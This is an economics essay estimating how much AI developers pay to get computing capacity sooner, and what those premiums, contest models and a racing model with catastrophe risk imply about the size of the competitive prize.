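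Patel gives no figures, but an invented example shows how to measure the premium. Suppose a programming task costs $1 and takes ten minutes in normal mode, and costs $3 and takes five minutes in fast mode. The user pays an extra $2 to save five minutes, or $24 an hour. Fast mode is worth paying for if the programmer costs an employer $60 an hour and would otherwise sit waiting, but not if the programmer can do something else in the meantime.

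These premiums mostly measure how impatient users are. BCG contrasts a system that answers customers at nine in the morning with one that summarises documents overnight. Only the first is urgent, whether or not any company is racing to build a better model. BCG expects providers to start charging more at busy times of day, as electricity markets do. If they do, the price of fast answers might rise only because more people are at work.

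Prices for chips and model output can move in opposite directions. Between late August and late November, B200 rents rose by 48% while Anthropic's prices for model output fell by 49%, according to Parekh.

A developer that uses fast answers to speed up its own research doesn't pay its own list price. When Anthropic's researchers use Claude in fast mode, the company gives up serving customers with the same chips, and public price lists don't show that loss. A better sign of racing would be the share of computing capacity a developer reserves for its own researchers while customers are waiting.

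## How much of the premium would they pay if they had no rival?

A company with no competitors would still pay something to open a data centre sooner, so willingness to pay for speed is evidence of a race only if it exceeds this no-rival benchmark. By the best public estimates, the benchmark is higher than any electricity premium that buyers are known to have paid.

### What goes into the benchmark

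For one month, the benchmark is

operating profit brought forward + loss of value of idle chips + financing and contract costs of delay − gain from buying equipment later.

Operating profit is the income from customers minus running costs such as power and staff. If the site will run for the same number of years whenever it opens, opening a month earlier brings all the profit forward by a month without adding to it, so the gain is a month's interest on that profit.

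Idle chips lose value as newer ones come out, but this matters only if the company already owns them. A delay also adds financing and contract costs, such as rent on an empty building, a fee to extend a loan or a minimum payment to a power supplier. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's power and data centre arrangements run for 20 years and include payments it owes whether or not it uses the capacity.

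The last term is the benefit of waiting. A company that hasn't bought its chips keeps its money for another month, then pays less for the same chips or gets better ones. This term also includes the value of having the option to wait.

The table uses invented numbers for a 100-megawatt site. The site's operating profits are worth $12 billion today, its chips cost $4 billion, interest is 0.5% a month, and chips of the same quality get 0.5% cheaper each month.

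| Effect of opening a month earlier | Chips not yet bought | Chips already delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit brought forward | $60 million | $60 million |
| Loss of value of idle chips avoided | $0 | $20 million |
| Financing and contract costs avoided | $5 million | $5 million |
| Gain from buying later given up | −$40 million | $0 |
| No-rival benchmark | $25 million | $85 million |

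If this company paid $50 million to gain a month, it would be racing in the first case and possibly not in the second. To tell which case applied, an outsider would have to know whether the chips were already in a warehouse.

An analyst can also easily count the same loss twice. A chip is worth what it will earn, so an analyst who treats the whole month's profit as lost should not also add the chip's loss of value. The third term should include ordinary interest on the project's loans only if the first term doesn't.

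### What a year's delay costs

The Carnegie Endowment model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues gives the most useful public estimate of the benchmark. It describes a hypothetical 100-megawatt US data centre filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips, which rent for $10 an hour at first and less as newer chips appear. Customers use them 70% of the time. The owner replaces the chips every four years, and each new generation is about as profitable as the last. After twelve years the site is worth eight times its average yearly earnings. The model discounts future cash flows at 6% a year after inflation, and averages the results for a site that starts on its own gas power and one that waits for a grid connection.

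Such a site is worth about $10 billion. Opening a year late reduces that value by $543 million, or $45 million a month. This is much less than the nearly $200 million a month the site would take in at full capacity, because the delay only postpones the revenue, and postpones many of the costs too.

At a 6% discount rate, receiving $10 billion a year late makes it worth $566 million less, or about $47 million for each month of delay. The model's estimate of $45 million a month is therefore almost entirely the cost of waiting for money. Since the model leaves out any lead over rivals, this estimate is close to what a company with no rivals would pay to avoid a month's delay, at least if it rents out its chips.

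The monthly figure is approximate, partly because the model discounts cash in whole years. In the model, a three-month delay costs $178 million, or $59 million a month. The rent affects the estimate more. Nearly $200 million a month is about $24 million a year per megawatt. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares contracts with annual rents per megawatt of $9.7 million to $18.7 million for a five-year commitment and up to about $40 million for a commitment of a few months. A lower rent would reduce the value of the site and of each month gained.

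Even so, $45 million is about three times the highest monthly premium estimated earlier for running a 100-megawatt site on its own gas power for ten years. The model also implies that doubling the price of turbines adds $168 million to the cost of a site that needs them. A company with no rival should therefore be willing to pay double for turbines that arrive three months sooner.

### Is a year worth double the price of power?

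Phillips-Robins and colleagues say a company should be willing to pay at least double the US price of power to open a site one year sooner. In their model, doubling the price for the life of the site costs $441 million, about $100 million less than a year's delay.

The claim is roughly right, but it depends on the price of power. For a site drawing a constant 100 megawatts, paying an extra $74 per megawatt-hour for twelve years would cost $543 million at a 6% discount rate, the same as the cost of the delay. Paying double to avoid the delay is therefore worthwhile if the original price is below $74 per megawatt-hour.

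At Rabobank's grid price of $90 to $95, doubling would cost about $660 million to $700 million, more than the delay would. But power is a tax-deductible business expense, so at a 25% tax rate the cost falls to about $500 million to $520 million, which makes paying double slightly better than waiting. Few companies would have to pay double for all twelve years. If a grid connection arrived after four years, the extra cost would be less than $290 million before tax.

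A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that a site with power for its chips will find demand "whatever the power costs". The arithmetic, which doesn't depend on who builds the best model, supports a weaker version of this claim.

### Working backward from cloud prices

Cloud prices offer another way to estimate what power is worth. Billimoria and Byers's estimate, the Value of Compute Load, measures short-run marginal value, meaning what one more unit of electricity is worth to someone whose computers are already in place. They also estimate the value of being flexible about when to use power and the value of contracting for computing in advance, which is closer to the value of time.

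Figures from the Carnegie model give a rough example of such an estimate. A 100-megawatt site that takes in $200 million a month uses 73,000 megawatt-hours in that time, so each megawatt-hour brings in about $2,700, around 30 times the price of grid power. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, the owner would pay nearly that much to keep them running. If the owner hasn't bought the chips yet, most of the $2,700 has to pay for them, and the power is worth far less. A short-run estimate therefore suits a company with a finished building and no electricity, but overstates what a company would pay while it is still planning.

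Hans Royal, an energy analyst, calculates a similar figure that he calls the Compute Heat Rate, the highest electricity price at which a data centre can still make a profit. In *The Good Citizen Paradox*, Royal (2026) estimates that it averages about $6,350 per megawatt-hour, ranging from $250 for basic services to at least $49,000 for training frontier models and the most expensive kinds of output. A training run has no paying customers, so the figure for training must depend on what the finished model will earn, which may depend on rivals.

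Parekh reports that Royal's estimates for the third quarter of 2026 were $5,631 for commercial AI and $12,791 for the most advanced developers. Advanced developers can afford about $7,200 more because each server earns them more. A monopolist with equally good models could afford at least as much, so this difference is not the part of the premium due to rivalry.

Cloud prices may also be too high to serve as a benchmark, because developers who are racing may have bid up the rent on chips. An analyst who used those prices to estimate what a company would pay without a rival would then overestimate that amount and underestimate how intense the race is.

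### Why Anthropic might hurry anyway

A company that sells its own models can earn much more from a chip than one that rents the chip out. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* reports that each server Anthropic switches on sooner to run its products "could be wildly profitable". Its example is a site in rural Louisiana with 245 megawatts of computing capacity. Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that now develops data centres, is building the site, and Fluidstack has signed a 15-year, $7 billion lease backed by Google, according to ICTbusiness' *Anthropic Signs New US Data Center Power Deal*.

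If the site opened a month early, Anthropic could take in an extra $1.3 billion or more, according to the investor and analyst estimates that Parekh summarises. Renting the chips would cost about $200 million. That would leave $1.1 billion, a margin of about 85%, if Anthropic used every chip to serve customers.

The company's accounts suggest a lower margin. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it had $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. In the third quarter, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and spending on computing by $4.3 billion (*Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Computing used up about 80% of the extra revenue, leaving a margin of about 20%. That is a useful low figure to compare with 85%, but it is a harsh test because the spending includes training and an unusual amount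 of expensive short-term capacity, and new chips may take time to fill with customers.

We can turn either margin into a benchmark by assuming that Anthropic leases the chips for five years, so that getting them a month earlier means returning them a month earlier. The gain is the profit from the first month minus today's value of the profit from the month given up at the end. That value depends on how profitable the chips will still be by then. The table uses Carnegie's 6% discount rate.

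| Margin on the $1.3 billion | Gain if profits last all five years | Gain if profits are gone by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | $278 million | $1.1 billion |
| 20% | $66 million | $260 million |

The range is $27 million to $449 million per 100 megawatts for each month gained. Carnegie's $45 million is near the bottom. Even $27 million is more than any of the electricity premiums estimated earlier.

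The same calculation explains why Anthropic would rent capacity at very high prices. At the short-term price of about $40 million a year per megawatt, 245 megawatts would cost $817 million a month, four times the long-term rent. If Anthropic could earn $1.3 billion from that capacity, it would still have about $480 million left after paying the rent. In the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing, which it told investors was significantly more expensive than its long-term supply. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter and named the short-term computing as one of two main reasons.

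Unexpected demand could also explain why Anthropic is in a hurry, and a monopolist that had misjudged its sales so badly would be rushing to buy chips too. Demand for Claude Code and Cowork took the company by surprise in 2026, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Anthropic says that customers consistently want more computing than it has, and that it has underestimated its needs before.

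### Does the profit depend on being ahead?

One objection is that customers pay Anthropic so much because its models are among the best. If it fell behind, its profit per server would shrink, so some of the profit in the benchmark may come from being ahead.

There is some evidence for this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because its models had become weaker relative to its rivals'. He also reads its filing as claiming that it will lose to those rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Customers can leave easily, while Anthropic has committed to billions in computing costs (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). When Anthropic capped usage at busy times, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios' *AI's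 compute wars* (2026). If Anthropic had no rival, customers it turned away might come back the next month, but those who switch to OpenAI may stay there.

With an 85% margin, a month is worth $278 million if profits last and $1.1 billion if they disappear within five years, as the right-hand column of the last table shows. A company that expects to be overtaken has more reason to earn what it can now, and that extra urgency should be counted in the rival component.

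But chips also become less profitable as they age. If ageing alone halved the monthly profit over five years, the gain from an earlier month would be $689 million even with no rival. Fear of being overtaken could then add at most $411 million. To divide the gain properly, an analyst would need the company's own profit forecasts, with and without better models from its competitors.

Rivals can also make a month less valuable, because competition lowers prices. A company with no competitors could charge more for Claude than Anthropic does. The benchmark should therefore be what Anthropic would pay if it had the same rivals and prices as today but no rival could overtake it.

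Even the part of the premium that is due to rivals need not reflect a belief in a winner-take-all prize. A business in any crowded market wants to open before its customers go elsewhere. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) describes Anthropic's lead as possibly fleeting and the market as unlikely to be winner-take-all. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has signalled that he would rather lose customers for a while than buy too much computing, according to Axios. This suggests he wouldn't pay any price for a lead, although such caution could also make sense in a winner-take-all race, since a bankrupt developer can't win.

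### Scarcity and credit

When supply is fixed, the price of an early place depends on how much the highest losing bidder would pay. Suppose a factory auctions ten early delivery slots and the eleventh-highest bidder is a utility willing to pay $10 million. An AI developer that would have paid $100 million gets a slot for about $10 million. If the factory had only eight slots to sell, the ninth-highest bid would set the price, which might be $30 million. The developer would then pay three times the premium, even though it was in no more of a hurry.

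*Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* (2026) derives a formula that divides the price of an AI request into the cost of energy, a charge for the limit on a site's power, and a charge for the time the request takes on a chip. The last two are shadow prices, meaning that each equals the value of one more unit of power capacity or chip time and falls to zero when there is some to spare. Reading a prompt and writing an answer use energy and chip time in different proportions, so an analyst could compare the prices of reading and writing to infer whether power or chips are short, at least in a market where prices follow costs. This would help the analyst decide which speed premium to study, but it wouldn't show whether chips are short because buyers are racing their rivals or because they simply have a lot of work to run.

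Tighter lending can also raise rents, whether or not the tenant has rivals. AI data centres cost about $50 million per megawatt. A landlord that borrows all of it and repays it in five equal yearly payments needs $12.2 million a year per megawatt at 7% interest, and $13.2 million at 10%. For 100 megawatts, the higher rate adds about $8 million a month to the rent, which is as much as some of the premiums for on-site power.

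Expensive credit also stops some data centres from being built, which makes existing ones more valuable. In its amended filing, Anthropic warned investors that if its suppliers can't borrow cheaply, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Cape Fear Advisors reports that about $214 billion of Anthropic's roughly $895 billion in commitments either depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or can be cancelled. If those projects fell through, Anthropic might rent expensive short-term capacity for longer, and an outsider could mistake that for a more intense race.

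Higher borrowing costs could raise or lower the speed premium. If fewer data centres open next year, rents will be higher then, and the difference in value between having chips now and having them later could shrink. But a developer with a half-finished building would lose more from each month of delay, because it would pay more interest. An analyst should therefore adjust for borrowing costs before comparing premiums from different years.

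### Comparing developers with other buyers

To isolate the part of the premium that comes from rivalry, we can compare what leading AI developers and other companies pay for the same thing. A bank or a film studio may want chips quickly, but it isn't trying to build the best model. If both types of buyer earned the same from a month of use, any extra that developers would pay could be put down to their rivals.

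The prices that Cape Fear Advisors collected show how easily this could go wrong.

| Supplier and buyer | Length of commitment | Yearly price per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, short contracts | 3 to 6 months | about $40 million |
| SpaceX to Anthropic and Google | 90 days' notice after an initial period | $22 million to $50 million (HSBC estimate) |
| IREN, recent contracts | 3 years | over $20 million |
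| IREN to Nvidia | 5 years | $18.2 million to $18.7 million |
| Nscale, average | 5 years | $13.45 million |
| IREN to Microsoft | 5 years | $9.7 million |

Anthropic and Google seem to pay two to five times as much as Microsoft, but the difference may not all come from racing. They can leave at short notice, while Microsoft has committed itself for five years. Nvidia mainly sells chips, yet it pays IREN nearly twice what Microsoft does for a contract of the same length. The date of the deal, the type of chip and the way each contract counts megawatts could all contribute to such a gap.

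A fair test would need contracts for the same chips, signed at the same time and for the same period, by buyers with equally good credit. Those will be hard to find, since no two data centre contracts look quite alike, according to The Information's *Desperation to Get Data Centers Online Is Reshaping Companies' Bargaining Power*. Large developers also get discounts, which would distort a simple comparison of prices. SpaceX charged its small customers more per chip than it charged Anthropic and Google, which would make the small customers appear to be the ones racing.

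Auction records would be better than contracts, because losing bids also show what buyers were willing to pay. But AI developers may bid more than other buyers because they earn more from each chip. The analyst would have to subtract that difference before attributing the rest of the premium to rivalry.

### Comparing training with customer service

Chips used to train a model earn nothing until the model is finished, so a developer that turns customers away while it trains is giving up immediate revenue for an earlier or better model. By the Louisiana estimate, Anthropic would lose about $530 million a month in revenue for every 100 megawatts it kept for research while customers were waiting.

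Anthropic expected to spend more than twice as much on training in 2026 as on serving customers, according to Parekh. That is a large sacrifice for a company short of chips. But a monopolist would also train new models, because it could sell better ones to more people at higher prices. This spending shows that the next model is valuable, but it is weak evidence that the model has to arrive before a rival's.

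The timing of training is more revealing. A source told Axios that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money. Suppose a training run takes four months if it pauses during peak hours and three months if it never pauses. If training without pauses costs $300 million in lost sales, a developer that chooses it values finishing a month sooner at $300 million or more. The analyst could then subtract from that figure what the new model would earn in the extra month if no rival could overtake the developer.

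This test would need internal records of how a developer divides its chips from hour to hour and how many customers it turns away, and public accounts include neither. The labels "training" and "customer service" can also mislead, since a developer may use the same chips for training at night and for customers during the day, or count the work of its own coding agents as customer service. A long training run may also continue through busy hours just because it is hard to stop and restart.

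### Watching what happens after a rival's release

If developers are racing, a strong new model from one of them should make the others more willing to pay for speed. An analyst could compare what they paid just before and after the release, using other buyers as a control group. Suppose the premium that developers pay rises from $10 million to $16 million per month gained, while the premium that other companies pay for similar capacity rises from $8 million to $12 million. The developers' premium rose by $6 million, but $4 million of that was probably due to the market as a whole, so only the other $2 million might be a response to the rival.

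The test needs the date each buyer agreed to its price, which is often much earlier than the announcement. Anthropic arranges computing 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub, and a large lease can take months to negotiate. If a deal is announced a week after a rival's release, it probably began well before that release. Short-term rentals would respond faster, and figures from Cape Fear Advisors imply that they made up about half of Anthropic's computing costs in the third quarter of 2026.

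The release also has to be a surprise. If everyone expected it, developers may have reacted months earlier, and the analyst would find no change even in a fierce race. The analyst could look for releases that were much better than forecasters had predicted, but there may be only a few of these a year.

A surprising release can also change the benchmark. It may show that customers will pay for something new, which would make chips more valuable even to a developer that didn't care who was ahead. Or it may draw customers away from the other developers, leaving them with spare chips and less reason to pay for more. Their spending would then fall just as their fear of losing the race increased.

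## What do the premiums imply about the size of the prize?

Even after subtracting the no-rival benchmark, an analyst can't work out the size of the prize without knowing how much a developer's odds of winning improve with spending. Economists study this with contest models, in which every competitor spends money trying to win and nobody gets that money back. They have applied these models to lobbying, war and competition in research.

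### From total spending to the prize

The simplest contest works like a lottery in which every dollar buys a ticket, so a firm that does a third of the spending has a one-in-three chance of winning. Economists call it a Tullock lottery, after Gordon Tullock, who described it in 1980. If a firm spends x and all the firms together spend X, its chance of winning is x/X, and one more dollar raises that chance by (X − x)/X². The firm keeps spending until the extra chance is worth exactly a dollar. With N identical firms, each spends X/N, and it follows that

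total spending = prize × (N − 1)/N.

Three firms together therefore spend two-thirds of the prize. If they spent $30 billion racing each other, the prize would be $45 billion. Each firm would pay $10 billion for a one-in-three chance of $45 billion, which is worth $15 billion, so its expected gain would be $5 billion. If only two firms had spent the $30 billion, the prize would be $60 billion.

As in the preemption games, the prize is only the difference in value between winning and losing, so the market could be worth many times $45 billion.

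In an all-pay auction, as *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) defines it, the firm that makes the most effort is certain to win. Each firm picks its spending at random, because a rival could beat any fixed amount by spending slightly more. On average the firms' combined spending equals the value of the prize, so $30 billion of spending suggests a prize of $30 billion. The firms gain nothing on average from taking part, much as rent equalisation leaves a leader no better off than a follower. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) shows that organisers who want as much effort as possible can all end up choosing this kind of contest.

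Total spending in a single all-pay auction can be far from the average. Three firms could each happen to spend nearly the full value of the prize, so an analyst who saw them spend $30 billion in total could not rule out a prize of just over $10 billion.

Contests can also be more or less sensitive to money than the lottery. In a general version, a firm's odds against a rival equal the ratio of their spending raised to some power. The table shows the size of the prize that $30 billion of spending by three firms would imply for four different powers.

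| Doubling a firm's spending multiplies its odds against a rival by | Share of the prize that the firms spend | Implied prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 7% | $450 billion |
| 1.4 | 33% | $90 billion |
| 2 (the lottery) | 67% | $45 billion |
| 2.8 | 100% | $30 billion |

When spending has little effect on the odds of winning, firms will spend $30 billion only for a very large prize. There is no reliable estimate of which row fits AI developers. The calculations also assume that each firm knows what winning is worth to the others. If that information is private, economists have no formula for how much firms will spend, even in the simplest symmetric case, so *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* finds the answer numerically.

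The inference changes again if each increase in speed costs more than the last, as it would when developers bid for scarce turbines. Doubling the prize doubles spending in the lottery, but quadruples it in an example from *Success functions in large contests* (2024) where costs rise with the square of effort. If spending on the race rose from $30 billion to $120 billion, the lottery would imply that the prize had quadrupled, when it might only have doubled.

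Developers also compete over a series of models rather than in one decisive contest. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) finds that expected total effort in multi-battle contests is always less than the value of the prize, partly because competitors who fall behind get discouraged. The upper limit on effort gets closer to the full value of the prize when it takes more battles to win. If the AI race resembles these contests, $30 billion of spending probably means the prize is worth more than $30 billion.

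All of these estimates depend on how much of the spending is due to rivalry. Alphabet is spending roughly $200 billion in 2026 to expand its AI capacity (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*). If three companies each spent that much and rivalry accounted for 5% of it, they would together be spending $30 billion on the race, and the lottery would imply a prize of $45 billion. If rivalry accounted for half, the prize would be $450 billion.

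### A race that adds to the danger

The contest models so far leave out the risk of catastrophe, which can make a developer go slower than the prize alone would justify. Gan includes both the prize and the risk, and works backward from how fast developers race instead of how much they spend.

The model follows three developers through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing capacity to use for making its AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A developer that uses a larger share to improve capabilities reaches the end of takeoff sooner but has less time to learn how to make its AI safe. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all three.

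Each developer tries to maximise

chance of no catastrophe × e^(−rT) × (B + pW).

Here T is the month in which the developer arrives and r is the monthly discount rate. B is what the developer's business is worth if it loses the contest, W is the extra prize for winning, and p is its chance of winning, which depends on everyone's arrival dates:

p = e^(−kT) / (the sum of e^(−kT) for all the developers).

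The contest sensitivity k measures how much a head start matters. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^k. If k is zero, the winner is random, and if k is very large, the first to arrive almost certainly wins. Gan's main case uses a k of 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals would have a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three were level.

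To see how fast they race, consider a developer that could arrive one month before the others. Its chance of winning would rise by k × (1/3) × (2/3), or about 1.7 percentage points. Gan assumes that W is three times B, so each developer expects to hold 2B if there is no catastrophe, and 1.7 points of the prize is worth 0.05B, or 2.5% of that. The developer also gains 0.25% from getting everything a month sooner. In general, its private gain from arriving a month earlier is

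r + k(N − 1)q/N,

where q is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to hold, which is one half in this case. The gain comes to 2.75%.

Against this, the developer must set the danger that it adds. Let V now stand for the hazard that the industry would avoid if every developer took one more month. Each developer causes a third of the total hazard, so by going a month faster it adds V/3 to the risk that it will lose everything. It stops speeding up when V/N equals its private gain. Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing condition,

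V = Nr + k(N − 1)q.

With Gan's numbers, V is 8.3% a month. At that speed, if all three developers took another month, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%, yet none of them would choose to slow down.

Under a common rule, the industry would pick one research share for all developers to maximise their combined payoff. Somebody wins the prize whatever the speed, so the prize gives the industry no reason to hurry, and the industry counts all of the hazard. It would slow down until V fell to r, which is 0.25% a month, whereas the racing developers' threshold is 33 times as high.

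| | V, in % a month | Computing used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate choices, no reward for a head start | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The tiny research shares in the lower rows are less strange than they look, because computing capacity doubles every six months in the model. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% therefore delays arrival by only four months, from 18 months to 22. If a common rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the best research share would be 7.7%, with a 47% chance of catastrophe.

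Removing the reward for a head start eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points of extra risk that racing creates, or 91%. If Gan first makes each developer count all the danger it causes, removing the reward then eliminates only 39% of the extra risk. The average over both orders is 65%. The order matters because the reward and the uncounted danger reinforce each other. A developer that ignores most of the danger it creates needs only a small reward to go much faster.

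Adding competitors makes the race more dangerous. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers and 81% with four. If one of three developers slows to the common rule's pace alone, the others cut their research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. But if all of them published their capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and they would slow down as much as under a common rule. They would then have no reason to pay extra to beat each other.

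### What a month is worth

If the stake is $1 trillion, the 2.75% gain from arriving a month earlier is worth $27.5 billion. About $2.5 billion of that comes from having the money sooner and $25 billion from better odds of winning.

A trillion dollars is a round but plausible figure for the stake. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*), and it was briefly worth more than $2 trillion when trading opened (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). These values don't measure the stake directly, because they include the company's existing business and already allow for the risks investors see.

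The $27.5 billion is also too high for a payment made in advance. The stake is what the developer would hold if no catastrophe occurred, and in Gan's main case the developer has only a 25% chance of receiving it. At the start of the takeoff, a 25% chance of receiving $1 trillion 18 months later is worth about $239 billion, so being a month earlier is worth about $6.6 billion.

Gan's formula for arrival dates implies that a developer would need about a fifth more research computing throughout the period to arrive a month sooner, after 17 months instead of 18. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn. At that rate, a fifth more for 17 months would cost about $5.5 billion. The developer could afford to pay perhaps 20% above the usual price. Its research bill would probably be larger by the time such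 a takeoff began.

All of this ignores the danger that the extra speed would add. At the racing speed, arriving a month earlier raises the developer's own risk of losing everything by V/3, which is also 2.75%, so the expected loss cancels the gain. The two must match in equilibrium, because otherwise the developer would already have moved chips into or out of research. A company with $1 trillion at stake could therefore be unwilling to pay even a dollar for another month of research speed. It might still pay to open a data centre early for the revenue from serving customers, which Gan leaves out.

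A developer that fears catastrophe will pay extra for research speed only if something is keeping it slower than it wants to be. Suppose a chip shortage holds all three developers to the pace of a 25% research share. Gan's figures imply that finishing a month earlier would then add danger worth about 2.28% of the stake, which reduces the gain from 2.75% to 0.47%, or $4.7 billion on a stake of $1 trillion. An analyst who ignored the danger would divide $4.7 billion by 2.75% and conclude that the stake was $172 billion, less than a fifth of its true size.

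The same balance between gain and danger applies to rules that require more safety research. Each developer still gains as much from a head start, so developers speed up when research becomes safer. If every developer must put 10% of its computing into safety instead of 5%, research rises from 50% to 59% of computing, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 67.5%. At 25% safety, developers put all the remaining 75% into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 54%. A common rule on speed would lower that chance to 4% with the same safety share.

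Real developers would leave something for their customers, so the 25% case probably exaggerates how much they would speed up. A smaller change gives a better idea of how much of the benefit is lost. If safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. In Gan's model, the developers respond by raising research to 61%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66%.

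Gan uses these results to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies voluntarily commit to safety controls and outside audits, but not to any limit on speed. In the model, the accord could make the race less dangerous but would not slow it down.

### Why the same race fits many prizes

Gan assumed how fast developers race rather than estimating it. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed that racing developers would use half their computing for research. Gan then chose the value of k that made them want to go that fast. The 2.75% is the gain needed to explain such a race, and we don't know whether developers expect to gain that much.

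The implied gain from being a month earlier depends heavily on how dangerous the race is. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, developers need much less reason to race at the same speed. V falls to 1.7% a month, so the gain from being a month earlier falls to about 0.57%, or $5.7 billion on a stake of $1 trillion.

If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, a prize for speed isn't needed to explain the race. Each developer would use at least half its computing for research just to get its income sooner, because it ignores most of the danger it causes. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates aren't about a full-speed takeoff, which should be riskier, but a developer that thought the risk was that low could race this fast without caring who came first.

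Even if we know the danger, we can infer only the product of k and q from speed. A large prize that depends weakly on arriving early can give the same racing condition as a small prize that depends strongly on it. The table shows four combinations, assuming three developers each have a stake of $1 trillion.

| Prize for winning | k | A year's lead multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 0.375 | 90 |
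| $750 billion | 0.15 | 6 |
| $1.5 trillion | 0.075 | 2.5 |
| $2.25 trillion | 0.05 | 1.8 |

In every row, the better odds from being a month earlier are worth $25 billion, so an analyst could not tell which row was right even with a perfect measurement of the rival component. The analyst would need other evidence about k, such as how often the first developer to reach a new capability keeps its customers once rivals catch up.

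We also can't infer the stake in dollars from a developer's speed. If B and W were both ten times larger, a developer would gain ten times as much from a head start and lose ten times as much in a catastrophe, so it would choose the same speed. Premiums are useful here because they are in dollars, but as the chip shortage example showed, they measure the gain left after the developer has allowed for danger.

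### When the buyers are wrong

A premium can show only how large the buyer believes the prize is. If developers disagree about the prize, the most optimistic one will tend to win the early delivery slots, so observed prices may reflect its beliefs more than the average developer's.

Many investors think the companies are too optimistic. In late October 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon signalled that they would keep spending heavily on data centres and chips while investors grew impatient for returns, according to Digital Journal's *Wall Street tech rout deepens on doubts over AI spending* (2026). Alphabet's shares had fallen more than 6% in July, the day after it raised its spending forecast to as much as $205 billion. In a Bank of America survey from late 2025, cited in Computing's *Google chief warns of 'irrational' surges*, a net 20% of fund managers thought companies were overspending.

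Lake reports that Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, expects the boom to destroy a great deal of capital as cheaper Chinese open models take market share. If Wood is right, the prize for leading may be much smaller than the premiums imply. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, replied that it was "illogical" to expect poor returns when demand is so strong that the company can't meet it. But Wood's concern is that customers will later have cheaper alternatives, and strong demand today doesn't rule that out.

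### What executives say about underinvesting

Executives often say they would rather build too much than too little, which suggests they believe a lot is at stake. But many of their reasons would apply even without a rival.

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, has called the risk of underinvesting "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting (Kiplinger, *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble*). One of his reasons is that the infrastructure lasts a long time and Alphabet could use it for other things. That makes overbuilding cheap, so he could be right even if the prize were modest. Lake (2025) gives his view of the race in its headline, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says there won’t be just one winner*. According to Quartz, he admits that the industry can "overshoot" and that no company would be immune if the boom collapsed.

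In October 2026, Porat made a similar case for building early. "By the time you need it, it's too late," she said. She justified the spending by customer demand, which would also be a good reason for a monopolist to spend. Kiplinger also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said in September 2026 that his company could use all the computing it plans to build "very profitably". He was worried about others overbuilding.

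In December 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said there was a risk of both doing too little and overextending, and that competition between companies, and with authoritarian states, creates "a lot of pressure to push things". This is better evidence of a race than Pichai's or Porat's remarks because it is more direct about rivals, but it doesn't show how much he thinks winning is worth.

Anthropic's stock market filing contains both risks he described. The company told investors that it depends on getting enormous amounts of computing in an "intensely competitive" market, according to Forlini. It also said it must expand revenue rapidly to pay for what it has already ordered, Kahn reports. Companies have legal reasons to be careful in such filings, so these statements are less likely to be boasting than statements in an interview. But a filing lists every serious risk without ranking them,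 so it doesn't show which of the two Anthropic fears more.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is unusual in having put a number on how much his company might misspend. In September 2025 he said that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that he thought the risk of building too slowly was higher, according to Fortune (2025). He worried that superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans, might be possible within three years and that Meta would not be ready to take advantage of it. He said this even though he thought it "quite possible" that AI was a bubble, Sherwood News reports.

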